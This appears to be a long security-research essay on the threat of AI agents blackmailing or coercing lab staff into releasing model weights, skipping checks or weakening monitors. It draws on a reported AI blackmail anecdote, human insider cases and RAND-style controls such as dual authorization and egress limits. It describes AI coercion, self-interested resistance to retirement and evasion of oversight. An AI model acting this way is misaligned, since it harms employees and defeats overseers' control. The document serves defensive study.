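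If Meftah's story is accurate, an AI has already blackmailed a real employee, threatening exposure to the company's leaders unless the employee stopped interfering. But Inc. Russia's account omits the names of the company and the model, whether the employee gave in, and how anyone found out. Meftah's firm has invested in Witness AI, which sells software for monitoring companies' AI systems and raised $58 million that week.

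The story closely resembles the blackmail test that Anthropic had publicized the year before, and its details could easily have changed as people passed it on. It could still be true, even though it comes from an investor in security software. Logs from the agent or a statement from the company would settle whether it happened. Until somebody produces them, the anecdote shouldn't count as evidence that an agent has blackmailed anyone, or of how often agents do so.

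Meftah said the agent believed it was protecting the employee and the company. An agent that reasoned this way could threaten someone just because it cared too much about finishing its work, even if it didn't fear replacement or want its freedom. The agents in the other two cases appear to have cared too much about finishing theirs.

### Why a case inside a lab might stay hidden

The matplotlib attack and the British incident came to light partly because the agents acted on public websites. A threat sent privately to an employee would leave much less for outsiders to find. An employee who gave in would have a strong reason to stay silent, and a lab that caught a failed attempt might prefer not to disclose it.

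The lack of a confirmed case is therefore better evidence against frequent coercion than against a few isolated attempts. Suppose each private threat has an independent 20% chance of becoming public. The chance that none would be public is 0.8³, or about 51%, after three threats and about 1% after 20. The 20% is a guess, and labs could raise the real figure by agreeing to publish the attempts they catch.

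## What do cases of coerced human insiders show?

There is no confirmed case of an AI coercing a lab employee, so the closest evidence comes from people who coerced other people. Coercion is rare among the known motives of insiders, and much less common than money. But one blackmailed clerk gave away secrets for seven years, and an armed gang forced two bank officials to help empty their bank's vault within about a day.

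### How often threats explain insider crime

The longest record concerns spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a report for the US Defense Department's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), covers 209 Americans. Most had been convicted. The others include people who defected or died before trial, if the evidence against them was clear.

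Coders worked from press reports, biographies and other published accounts. They recorded each person's motives and judged which was the main one if there were several. Herbig grouped the results by the year people began spying. In the table, "divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States.

| Began spying | People | Coercion the only or main motive | Coercion played any part | Money the only or main motive | Divided loyalties the only or main motive |
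|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 5 | 7 | 30 | 15 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 0 | 2 | 47 | 13 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 0 | 2 | 25 | 24 |

Coercion was therefore the main motive for five of the 209 people, or 2.4%, and played some part for 11, or 5.3%.

Herbig attributes the decline to the loss of two kinds of leverage. Communist governments could threaten a person's relatives in Eastern Europe until the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and blackmailers could threaten to expose someone as gay until Americans became more accepting. Both explanations are plausible, but the decline came too early to fit them well. Coercion had already disappeared as a main motive among people who started spying in the 1980s, when communist governments still ruled Eastern Europe and exposure could still end a career. This was probably not chance, because if the five coercion cases had been distributed randomly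 among the 209 people, all five would have fallen in the earliest group only about 0.3% of the time. Part of the explanation may be that many young servicemen in the 1980s offered secrets for money, so they did not need to be coerced.

Counting volunteers also makes coercion look rarer than it is among people who were recruited. Of the 67 people who began in 1990 or later, about 27 were recruits, and foreign intelligence services had recruited only about 16 of those. Coercion wasn't the main motive for any of the recruits. But if it were the main motive for 5% of all recruits, a group of 27 would still contain no such case about a quarter of the time, so the recent record can't rule out a rate that high.

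British evidence supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), which became the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) in 2023, published its Insider Data Collection Study in 2013. The study covered more than 120 cases, including spying, leaks and fraud. According to CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk*, the cases came from the UK and overseas. NPSA reports that 76% were self-initiated, meaning that someone already in the job saw an opportunity and took it, and 6% involved people who had joined in order to do harm.

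Coercion can account for at most the remaining 18%, unless the study counted some coerced people as self-starters, and the real share is probably much lower. Guidance from CPNI (2021) puts staff whom a third party has "coerced or recruited" in a single category, which would also include people who took a bribe or helped a friend. The 2013 study's list of primary motives, led by financial gain at 47%, did not include coercion.

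### Why the figures could be wrong in either direction

Both studies cover only discovered cases. Martin and Mercer argue that insiders' secrecy leads organizations to underestimate how much insider activity there is. Whether they also underestimate the share due to threats depends on whether coerced insiders are harder to catch than greedy ones. They may be, because a person who gives in once and never hears from the blackmailer again has no unexplained income and leaves investigators little to find. Or guilt and fear may make them confess, which would make them easier to catch. But confessions made up only 6 to 13% of the known ways the Americans' spying came to light, depending on the period, so few spies of any kind seem to give themselves up.

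What people say after an arrest is also unreliable. Herbig warns that spies tend to see their past intentions generously, and for some of them a later justification is the only evidence of motive. Defendants have a reason to claim coercion, since it makes them look less guilty. But someone who was blackmailed may say they did it for money, because the truth would reveal the secret they were protecting. Researchers who code cases by motive can also mistake coercion for greed when the blackmailer pays the victim.

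A more basic limit is that neither study includes people who refused. If a foreign service threatened 100 employees and 95 went straight to security, at most five would appear in a database of spies. The 2.4% is the share of known American spies who acted mainly because of a threat, not the chance that a threat will succeed. Nobody has good data on that chance for employees with access to secrets.

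Another reason human recruiters rarely threaten people may be that other methods work so well. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who collected information for China, befriended a Pentagon weapons analyst named Gregg Bergersen. Kuo paid for their trips to Las Vegas, offered him a future job and let him believe that his documents were going to Taiwan. Herbig also quotes a CIA study of how professional handlers reassure and steady a spy so that the spying can continue for as long as possible, and fear is a poor basis for such a relationship. An AI that expects to be retired within days doesn't have two years to build a friendship, so the low rate of threats in human spying may be a poor guide to how often an AI would use them.

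### John Vassall

In 1954 the British Admiralty sent John Vassall, a clerk, to the embassy in Moscow to work for the naval attaché. He was gay, and sex between men was then a crime in both Britain and the Soviet Union. A local employee of the embassy introduced him to new friends, who got him drunk at a party and photographed him with several men. Some months later, Soviet intelligence officers showed him the pictures and threatened him with prosecution and disgrace. He began handing over documents in 1955.

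He was a junior official throughout, but junior officials handled the files, so he needed no one's help to take them. In Moscow he took papers out of the embassy for his handlers to copy. After he returned to London in 1956, he carried documents home from the Admiralty, photographed them in his flat and put them back the next day.

This went on for seven years, apart from a pause in 1961, when the arrest of another group of Soviet spies in Britain made his handlers cautious. Information from a Soviet defector led investigators to him, and the police arrested him in September 1962. He served ten years of an 18-year sentence.

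Vassall's case fits the theory that a blackmailer who wants a continuing supply has reason to protect the victim. His handlers kept his secret, told him to stop spying when they thought he was in danger, and paid him about as much as the Admiralty did. His case also shows how quickly the first secret stops mattering. Once he had passed on his first documents, exposure would mean a long prison sentence, which was worse than anything in the photographs.

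The money makes Vassall's motive hard to classify. He said he had acted out of fear, but he also rented an expensive flat and bought good clothes. The writer Rebecca West doubted his story and suspected that the party was meant to give him an excuse if he was ever caught. Hardly anyone else has suggested this, and the Soviets were known to use such traps. It is more plausible that the blackmail got him started and the money then made it easier to go on. Someone coding his case could reasonably record coercion, money or both.

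Vassall's spying could continue for seven years because the Admiralty kept producing new documents, and each year gave investigators another chance to catch him. A coerced insider would have to take model weights out of a lab only once, so the lab would have far fewer chances to notice.

### The Northern Bank robbery

In a tiger kidnapping, criminals take a hostage to force someone else to commit a crime for them. The criminals stalk their victims beforehand, which gives the crime its name. Bank staff are common targets, and the best-known case is the Northern Bank robbery in Belfast.

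On the evening of December 19, 2004, armed men, some posing as police officers, entered the homes of two bank officials, Chris Ward and Kevin McMullan. They held Ward's family at home and took McMullan's wife to another location. They told the two men to go to work as usual the next day at the bank's cash center in central Belfast.

Ward and McMullan worked through Monday among colleagues who didn't know what was happening. Late that afternoon, Ward walked out with a sports bag holding about £1 million, apparently as a test. That evening, he and McMullan moved crates of banknotes from the building to a van, which made two trips. The gang took £26.5 million.

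The coercion lasted about 24 hours and ended because the robbers had the money. They let McMullan's wife go in a forest late on Monday night, hours after the money was gone, and she walked to find help. The police and the British and Irish governments blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied involvement. Prosecutors later put Ward on trial as the gang's inside man, but their case collapsed in 2008 and the court acquitted him. No court has convicted anyone of the robbery itself.

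The gang took two families hostage, presumably because one official couldn't have done the job alone. A rule that requires two people is weaker when one attacker can threaten both. Ward's trial also shows that coerced insiders may not be believed, which gives them a reason to stay quiet afterward. That reason is stronger if the threat came in a message nobody else saw.

Ward and McMullan's honest pasts did not protect them, because the coercion in this case did not depend on a secret. Almost everyone has somebody they would commit a crime to save. In the inequality that describes when a threatened person complies, the harm from refusing was the possible death of a relative, which outweighs almost any penalty an employer or a court could impose.

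### Octo Tempest

Octo Tempest is Microsoft's name for a loose criminal group that other security companies call Scattered Spider. In October 2023, Microsoft described the group's members as native English speakers who broke into companies to steal data and extort money, and had begun working with the ransomware gang BlackCat. The group usually relied on deception, such as phoning a company's help desk and pretending to be an employee who had lost access to an account.

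In rare cases, according to Microsoft, the criminals threatened people instead. They called and texted employees, mentioned home addresses and the names of relatives, and threatened violence unless the employee shared the credentials for the company's systems. An employee could comply alone in a few minutes, since the criminals did everything after the login themselves. Microsoft didn't publish how many employees were threatened or how many gave in, so we can't calculate a success rate from this case.

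Arrests have hurt the group but have not clearly ended it. US prosecutors announced charges against five alleged members in November 2024, and one of them, Noah Urban, received a ten-year sentence in August 2025. Between those dates, investigators linked the group to attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods. British police arrested four people over those attacks in July 2025, and in September prosecutors charged two teenagers over an earlier attack on London's transport authority. Public accounts of the group's best-known break-ins, including the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts, describe deception and don't mention threats against staff.

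Of these three cases, Octo Tempest most resembles what an AI could do, because the criminals never had to meet the employee. They worked by phone, using personal details they had looked up. They lied when lying was enough and made threats only occasionally, which gives some support to the argument that an AI would turn to coercion after easier approaches had failed. But the threats were of violence, and an employee could believe that a human criminal might turn up at their address.

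### How victims of sexual blackmail respond

Studies of sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate images of the victim, have much larger samples. In 2018, Janis Wolak, David Finkelhor and colleagues published a survey of 1,385 young adults who had experienced it, 572 of them before they turned 18. About half had kept it to themselves, and few had gone to the police. For some, the threats had lasted more than six months.

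Complying doesn't seem to reliably end the threats. In a 2017 survey of about 2,000 young victims by the American charity Thorn, most said they had complied to make the threats stop, and most of those who complied said the threats had continued. The theory of blackmail predicts this when the victim can't hold the blackmailer to a promise. However, the survey relied on volunteers. Somebody who ignored one crude message and heard nothing more may not have taken part, so the sample probably overstates both how often people comply and how long the threats continue.

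These numbers don't apply directly to employees who have passed security vetting. Many of the victims were teenagers, and the person threatening them was often a former partner. The demands were usually for more images, money or a renewed relationship. If an AI told a lab employee to release model weights, the employee would have to commit a serious crime against their employer, with a good chance of prison, and should be less likely to comply than these victims were. The surveys may be a better guide to small requests, such as skipping a check, which do the employee little harm at first.

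Insiders probably resemble these victims more in staying silent than in complying. An adult with a career may be less ashamed of an intimate photograph than a teenager is, but telling the security department could put their job at risk. In the most relevant study, MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, researchers sent employees three messages modeled on real ones from foreign recruiters, each making the recruiter's purpose clearer than the last. At most 39% of the employees reported them. The researchers then interviewed employees who had reported the messages and employees who hadn't, and found that the two groups differed in their attitudes and intentions.

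MITRE tested approaches, not threats, and the reporting rate under threat could be higher or lower. An employee can delete an odd message from a stranger, so some of those who didn't report may have had no interest. Deleting a threat doesn't end it, so a threatened employee has much more reason to ask for help, but may also have more to hide. Still, the result shows that a lab can't assume most of its staff will report. The 40% reporting rate in the earlier example of ten threatened employees was invented, but it is about as high as this study would support.

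### How an AI coercer would differ

The table separates what the cases show from what can only be inferred about an AI that threatens an insider.

| | Evidence | Inference about an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical threat | Armed men held the bank officials' relatives; Octo Tempest threatened violence by phone and text | It couldn't hold a hostage itself, but it could bluff or pay somebody |
| Fear of punishment | A US court has jailed a member of Octo Tempest; Vassall's Soviet handlers never stood trial in Britain | Prison means nothing to it, and shutdown deters it only if it takes shutdown into account |
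| Patience | Soviet intelligence used Vassall for seven years; the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh worked for 59 hours | It doesn't get tired, but it can't wait beyond its own retirement |
| Scale | The Belfast gang needed a team to control two households; one criminal used Claude against at least 17 organizations | It could threaten many employees at once, with a greater risk that one of them reports it |
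| Workplace records | Organizations give AI systems access to large volumes of data, as Martin and Mercer point out | It could find leverage in files, where the Soviets had to set a trap |
| Dependence on others' systems | AISI stopped all its test runs within an hour of an alert | A quick report could remove the coercer, unless a copy is running elsewhere |

The lack of physical force probably matters most, because an AI acting alone has leverage mainly over people with something to hide, whereas a gang can threaten anyone who has a family. Martin and Mercer consider AI's limited ability to act on physical objects a major difference from human insiders, but note that robots and drones are narrowing it. An AI can also hire people, though any accomplice could go to the police. It would be much easier for the AI to falsely claim that someone is waiting outside an employee's house, and the employee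 might not be willing to test the claim.

Access to records helps an AI coerce people, but the human cases suggest that this advantage has limits. Vassall's secret would not have been in the embassy's correspondence, because he had good reason to keep it out. Most people are just as careful with secrets that could ruin them. An AI that reads a company's mail will probably find few secrets serious enough to make someone release model weights, but many minor embarrassments that might be enough to extract a small favor.

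Reporting a threat can also achieve more when the coercer is a lab's own AI agent rather than a human, because the lab can switch the agent off. When Ward and McMullan were at work on Monday, telling a colleague might have got their relatives killed, because the bank had no control over the gunmen. If Vassall had confessed to his ambassador, the Soviets would still have had the photographs.

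## Which controls stop one coerced person from delivering anything?

A threat gains the AI nothing if the person it threatens can't deliver what it demands. The truck drivers in Schelling's example couldn't open their own locks, and a lab can put its staff in a similar position. If the administrator in the invented case can't release the weights alone, her approval tonight won't be enough, however much she fears for her career.

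The trucks carried signs saying so. A lab can likewise state its approval rules in internal documents, which an agent with access to staff mail can probably read. An agent that knows the rules might then demand something smaller that the coerced person can do alone, so protecting only the weights isn't enough.

### Five levels of security

Much of the current thinking about these controls goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organization RAND (2024). The report describes five security levels for AI developers, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it. It drew on interviews with 32 experts and lists extortion among 38 ways of stealing weights.

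| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that would limit a coerced insider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Staff have only the permissions they need; the lab logs access |
| 2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate effort | Logs that nobody can edit; physical security keys for logging in |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two approvals for changes to sensitive code; no permanent access; few people who can copy weights |
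| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A 24-hour delay on changes to the code that guards the weights; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision for everyone who enters |

Level 2 isn't designed to stop insiders, and RAND considered them one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level. A lab that worries about coercion therefore needs at least level 3. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet achieve level 5.

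The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, is trying to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the group's first draft standard, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider threat. They include no measures designed specifically for such a model, but they expect defenses against foreign states to address many of the same threats. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from the US think tank IFP, calls for a national program to reach that level, with work on personnel as well as hardware, software and buildings.

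### Two approvals instead of one

With dual authorization, the administrator could submit the transfer, but it wouldn't go through until a colleague approved it from a separate account. Thiergart and colleagues recommend technical enforcement, for example by dividing a cryptographic secret between two people so that neither part works alone. A policy that only required staff to consult a colleague wouldn't protect her, because she could ignore it under pressure.

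Suppose again that an AI threatens ten people, each of whom has an independent 2% chance of complying. If any one of them can release the weights, the AI has an 18.3% chance of success. If it needs two of them, its chance is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ = 1.6%

The calculation subtracts the chance that nobody complies and the chance that exactly one person does. It assumes that any two of the ten can approve the transfer together, that both do so in time, that nobody can get around the rule and that nobody reports the threat.

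But colleagues probably don't decide independently. In the earlier example, 4% of threatened people complied in the fearful half of workplaces, and nobody complied in the trusting half. So the AI has a 16.8% chance of finding at least one compliant person among ten colleagues, and about a 2.9% chance of finding at least two. Dual authorization still cuts the risk, but by a factor of about six instead of eleven.

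Thiergart and colleagues would also require at least one of the two approvers to be a custodian, someone who has passed the strictest vetting. If only two of the ten threatened people were custodians, the AI's chance of success under the original assumptions would fall from 1.6% to about 0.6%. But custodians would then become the people most worth threatening, so a lab needs to look after them especially well.

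NIST, the US standards agency, suggests making collusion harder by rotating who approves requests. Rotation also makes it harder for an AI to predict whose approval it will need, much like the random pairing of watchmen that Schelling described.

Separation of duties splits a task between people. For example, an administrator who moves files might have no access to the keys that decrypt them. If she sent the encrypted weights to outside storage, nobody there could use them without the key. Unlike a second approver, the person who manages the keys doesn't have to notice that anything is wrong with the administrator's request.

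### Fewer people with less access

Least privilege means giving each person only the permissions their job requires. Someone who runs experiments usually needs a model's answers, not its weights, so threatening that person shouldn't get the AI a copy. At level 3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a connection with limited output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them.

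Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic. Coercion is a reason to make the cut, but limiting access does little if one of the remaining people can still act alone.

Temporary access protects people from being threatened over permissions they no longer use. If the administrator's right to transfer weights expired after each job, she would have to request it again before she could comply with a threat, and someone could ask why she wanted it.

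These controls depend on the lab knowing where every copy of the weights is, because requiring a second approval on the main servers does not protect a copy stored elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, the speaker said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops.

### Making weights slow to move

Labs can also keep weights on hardware that lets data out only slowly. Thiergart and colleagues call for "weight enclaves", separate areas within an already isolated network that run only code the lab has tested and signed. Staff can send the model questions and receive its answers without handling its weights. A physical limit on outgoing data makes copying the weights impractically slow, even if nobody notices the attempt.

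A one-terabyte weight file takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit a second and 9.3 days at 10 megabits a second, if the transfer uses the whole connection without interruption.

But the thief may not need the whole file. RAND says that a model can still perform well with each weight stored in only four bits, and that part of a model might be dangerous by itself. It advises labs to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file. The table applies that advice to four limits. The two slowest come from RAND's suggestions of a monthly allowance for an individual researcher at level 3 and a yearly cap of 5% of the weights' size at level 4.

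| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 50 gigabytes a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month | 83 years | 8 years |

In July 2026, AISI took three days to notice that its test agents were misbehaving. If a lab took that long to notice a transfer at 10 megabits a second, the transfer would have sent about a third of the full file, or all of a version a tenth of the size. The yearly and monthly limits leave a much wider margin.

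Experts who spoke to RAND argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were very useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Who is right depends partly on what the model is for. Fifty gigabytes a year averages about 13 kilobits, or very roughly 400 tokens of plain text, a second. A small research group might manage with that, but a popular chatbot couldn't. Thiergart and colleagues designed their enclaves mainly for research inside a lab, where strict limits are more realistic.

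Enforced delays also give people time to act. At level 4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours before a change to the code that guards the weights takes effect, so that several people can see it and block it. A lab could apply the same delay to transfers. If the agent demanded approval tonight, the administrator could truthfully reply that the transfer would not start until tomorrow, and she would have the night to report the threat or change her mind.

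Limits on outgoing data don't protect secrets as small as a password, so RAND recommends physical security keys from level 2 onward. When a key is also required, an employee who reads out a password over the phone, as Octo Tempest's victims might have done, hasn't given the caller enough to log in.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the 2024 framework to techniques that improve AI systems, some of which a person can give away in a brief conversation. An AI that works inside a lab may already know many of them, so it has less reason than a foreign spy to threaten someone to get them.

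### Protecting oversight and compute

RAND's security levels cover weight theft, so a lab could score well on them and still let one manager exempt a model from monitoring. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that NIST should develop voluntary security standards for leading AI developers that cover unauthorized changes to AI systems as well as theft. Coercion makes it more important to cover such changes, because the favors ordinary employees are most likely to grant are small ones that weaken oversight.

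Dual authorization works for these favors when they involve a setting in a computer system. The lab can require two approvals to switch off a monitor or exempt a model from a check, and make each exemption expire automatically. It can also regularly compare its running software with a verified reference copy. RAND recommends this for software that protects the weights and notes that labs could extend it to other systems. The comparison would reveal that someone had altered a monitor, even if they had bypassed the approval process.

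Judgments are harder to protect. If an AI threatens a researcher into softening a test report, a second signature does little when the second signer reads only the report. The second signer needs the original results and should preferably reach a conclusion before seeing the researcher's.

For compute, a lab can give each employee a fixed allowance and require someone from another team to approve anything above it. A coerced employee could then give the AI some extra running time but not a large share of a data center. If allocations expire each month, the AI also has to get the employee to renew them.

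Tamper-evident logs don't physically stop anyone from complying, but they make compliance much harder to hide. RAND recommends logs that accept new entries but don't allow edits. At level 4, a one-way connection could send them to a separate network, out of reach of anyone who wanted to alter them. In the original compliance example, raising the chance of detection from 20% to 50% was enough to make the administrator refuse. RAND advises labs to deter employees by telling them that access to the weights is monitored.

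### How a second check can fail

Banks and nuclear forces have long relied on checks by more than one person, and some of the best-known failures of these checks involved no coercion. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon and instead sent them nearly $900 million. The bank required three people to approve the payment, and all three did because they misunderstood the payment software in the same way.

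In August 2007, US Air Force crews in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, thinking the missiles carried no live warheads, and the bomber flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. Several crews in turn had failed to do checks that would have revealed the warheads.

These cases show that additional people add little protection if they make the same mistake or assume someone else has looked. They don't show how often a second person prevents a disaster, because they are famous for the checks that failed. The same could happen at a lab where staff approve dozens of requests a day. A coerced request might be harder to catch than an honest mistake, because the person making it has a reason to make it look normal. The approver needs to see what is moving, where it is going and why, and should be able to refuse without annoying their boss.

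The Northern Bank robbery showed that coercion can defeat a second check too. An AI would need leverage over two people instead of one, which is harder to find, but perhaps not much harder if both have secrets in the same mail system.

Emergency access creates another weakness. NIST tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. RAND notes that systems requiring two approvals commonly have a route for urgent access, but insists that nobody should be able to bypass the approvals that protect security code. Labs can largely avoid this conflict by letting anyone on duty stop a model, either by shutting it down or by cutting its network connection, while always requiring two people to copy its weights. It is hard to think of an emergency that would require a lab to send its weights to outside storage within minutes.

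Isolated networks have exceptions too, including accidental ones. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks that should have had no outside connection. A lab needs to test regularly whether its network is isolated, even if it was designed to be.

Some administrators may be able to bypass a two-person rule by changing the approval rules or creating new approvers, so coercing one of them could be enough. Changes to the approval system therefore need two approvals. Deleting logs should also need two approvals, because logs provide little evidence if the administrator whose actions they record can delete them alone.

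A lab's rules may not bind the staff of a cloud company that owns the machines. RAND recommends that no outside service have access to the weights at level 3, and it suspected a standard cloud service couldn't meet level 4. Confidential computing would help. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, using a key that never leaves it, so an administrator who controls the rest of the machine can't read them.

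RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important, but the AI chips of 2024 didn't protect it against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial suppliers still exclude such attacks from their threat models. A coerced cloud technician with physical access therefore remains a risk. Confidential computing also doesn't stop cloud staff from supplying compute, because it hides what a machine is processing but doesn't control who uses it.

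Older two-person rules didn't have to deal with AI agents that hold one of the two approvals. Such an agent needs to coerce only one person, so its chance of success in the example rises from 1.6% back to 18.3%. The same is true if the approval belongs to another copy of the same model that would make the same choice, or if the agent can approve requests through a manager's account.

NIST's guidance calls for approval by "two authorized individuals", by which NIST presumably meant people. Pistillo and colleagues found that most government rules on insider risk also define an insider as a person, so an organization could follow them without checking what its AI agents can do. A lab can solve the immediate problem by letting agents block requests but never counting them as one of the two approvers. This rule may become harder to sustain as agents do more of the technical work, because human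 approvers may understand less of what they approve and rely on an agent to explain it.

### The cost in speed

Strict controls slow research down. Researchers couldn't write and test code interactively inside the enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues propose. Each enclave would also have to fit in a single facility, and any transfer above the data limit would have to use encrypted physical storage. They admit that this might make training a model across several sites infeasible. Even at level 3, RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work doesn't meet its requirements, because it needs full access to the weights. Some of that work is safety research, so a badly designed control could make it harder to find out whether a model is misaligned.

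Only a few actions need dual authorization. Suppose a lab copies a full set of weights ten times a month, and a second person spends half an hour checking each request. That takes five hours a month. Requiring the same check for 10,000 ordinary code changes a month would take 5,000 hours, or the full working time of about 30 people, and many of them would probably start approving changes without reading them. Reserving dual authorization for rare and serious actions therefore saves staff time and makes the checks more reliable.

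This reply is convincing for copying weights, which is rare and can't be undone. It is less convincing for oversight, where a harmful favor may be as minor as postponing a test or toning down a sentence. Staff make such decisions all the time, so a lab can't assign two people to each one, but it can review a random sample afterward, since most can still be reversed. If reviewers check one decision in ten, they have a 10% chance of seeing any given coerced decision. If the employee grants the AI ten such favors, they have a 65% chance of seeing at least one.

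## Which controls remove leverage and bring threats to light?

Dual authorization and limits on outgoing data protect model weights well, but they are less effective against small favors that one manager can grant alone. To prevent those favors, a lab has to weaken the threats themselves and learn of them sooner. It can reduce the number of secrets that could be used against employees, keep AI agents from accessing the ones that remain, and make it quick and safe for anyone who is threatened to ask for help.

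### The exclusion of gay employees

For decades the US government tried to protect itself from blackmail by firing gay employees. The U.S. Senate's *Interim Report on Employment of Homosexuals and Other Sex Perverts in Government* (1950) concluded that gay people were unsuitable for federal jobs and were "security risks in positions of public trust" (quoted in Adkins, 2016, *These People Are Frightened to Death*). The official reasoning was that people with so much to lose would give a foreign agent whatever he asked for to keep their sexuality secret.

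The Senate report offered little evidence. According to the website Today in Civil Liberties History, it cited no gay government employee whom a blackmailer had forced to reveal secrets. It relied instead on the case of Alfred Redl, an Austrian intelligence officer who spied for Russia before the First World War, and historians have since found better evidence that he spied for money.

In April 1953, President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 made "sexual perversion" a ground for dismissing federal employees. According to a historical investigation by NASA (2022), the government from then on officially treated the employment of gay staff as a national security issue. Sarbin (1991) reports in *Homosexuality and Personnel Security* that more than 600 people were dismissed on this charge in 16 months. Some of them worked for the Post Office or the Department of Agriculture and would have had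 few secrets to give away.

In 1957 a five-member Navy board under Captain S. H. Crittenden found that gay personnel posed no greater security risk than anyone else, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Court of Appeals Upholds the Navy's Ban on Homosexuality*. The board still recommended keeping the Navy's ban on gay personnel, and the Navy kept the report from the public until the 1970s.

The Defense Department's research center, PERSEREC, returned to the question in the 1980s. McDaniel (1989), in *Preservice Adjustment of Homosexual and Heterosexual Military Accessions*, used a survey that about 74,000 military applicants and recruits completed in 1983. He compared recruits the services later discharged for homosexuality with everyone else. The discharged recruits had behaved better at school and scored higher on tests of ability, but had used more drugs and alcohol. Overall, he judged them as well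 adjusted as the average heterosexual recruit, or better. His sample of homosexual recruits included only those the services had found out, and he didn't study whether they were vulnerable to blackmail.

Sarbin, also writing for PERSEREC, did consider blackmail. The center's database then listed 117 Americans who had spied or tried to spy since 1945. Six were gay. Five of them had volunteered to spy, and one had joined a friend. Sarbin concluded that none of the six had been a target of blackmail, although one claimed he had been coerced.

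The ban may have kept these numbers low, but it removed only the people whom investigators discovered. Those who stayed had to hide more carefully, because they would now lose their jobs if discovered. The danger of blackmail was still real. Clayton Lonetree, a US Marine who spied for the Soviet Union while guarding the Moscow embassy, told investigators that his handler had asked which staff members were gay. Such blackmail succeeded against John Vassall, but much of the leverage came from the British law that made gay sex a crime.

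Sarbin writes that a blackmailer's power comes from the penalties that follow disclosure, such as disgrace, dismissal or prison. Once a person is ready to make the secret public, he writes, their vulnerability "virtually disappears." Yet the government also refused clearances to openly gay men, who could no longer be blackmailed over being gay. An article in Law and History Review describes three who had to fight for their clearances. In 1975, Otis Tabler became the first openly gay person to obtain one.

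The Pentagon was slow to give up the argument that sexual orientation was a security concern. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reports that the Pentagon rejected an earlier PERSEREC study for going beyond its assigned question. Sarbin, a co-author, replied, "We let the report go where the data suggested it should go." GAO, the audit office of Congress, later noted that the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff no longer considered sexual orientation a major security concern.

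An employer that fires people over a debt or an affair gives blackmailers more leverage, because exposure would then mean losing a job on top of any other harm. This increases *h* in the compliance inequality. Some conduct is still a good reason to remove someone, whether or not anyone could exploit it. Heuer (1996) reviewed past espionage cases and research on sexual behavior, and concluded that self-control and maturity mattered more to security than particular sexual practices. A lab could limit punishment to conduct that affects the job, and tell employees in advance which private matters it won't act on.

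### What the clearance rules say now

*Security Executive Agent Directive 4*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), has set the rules for deciding who may hold a US security clearance since June 2017. Officials may not count anything against a person solely because of their sexual orientation or because they have had mental health counseling. They must still consider "the potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation, or duress," and hiding conduct that would damage an applicant's standing if it became known counts against the applicant.

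The directive also gives people credit for removing leverage. Debts count less against someone who is getting financial counseling and whose problem is coming under control, and sexual behavior counts less if nobody could still use it to coerce the person. ODNI (2017) also allows officials to give less weight to a crime committed under coercion, once the pressure has ended.

The administrator in the invented case hid a dismissal when she applied for her job. These rules would give her credit for promptly correcting her application "before being confronted with the facts." It is unclear whether a blackmailer's message counts as being confronted. A lab writing its own policy could settle this by treating a correction as voluntary even when a threat prompted it. Otherwise, she would lose her best reason to confess once she was threatened.

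ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017) requires clearance holders to report any attempt to obtain classified or legally protected information from them by blackmail or coercion. The report must include details such as the date, the method of contact and the information sought. Anyone who fails to report can lose their clearance, but the directive doesn't promise that people who do report will keep theirs. Directive 4 counts voluntary reporting in a person's favor, but also requires officials to resolve any doubt in favor of national security. According to the trade site ClearanceJobs, the self-reporting rules can be murky and sometimes lead to allegations that employees have broken them.

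A lab that copied these rules would miss some of the threats an AI might make. The reporting duty covers demands for information, so it wouldn't clearly apply if an AI threatened an official to get a safety test postponed. Directive 4 gives specific credit for reporting threats from foreign sources, which wouldn't obviously include a model running on a domestic server. A lab's rule should cover any threat meant to influence someone's work, whatever the demand and whether it comes from a person or an AI.

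### What an AI agent can read

An AI agent that reads staff email has access to possible leverage, such as evidence of affairs, debts and unguarded remarks. Chat contains similar material, health records contain diagnoses, and personnel files contain complaints and disciplinary findings. An agent with access to several of these sources can also combine facts that would reveal little separately.

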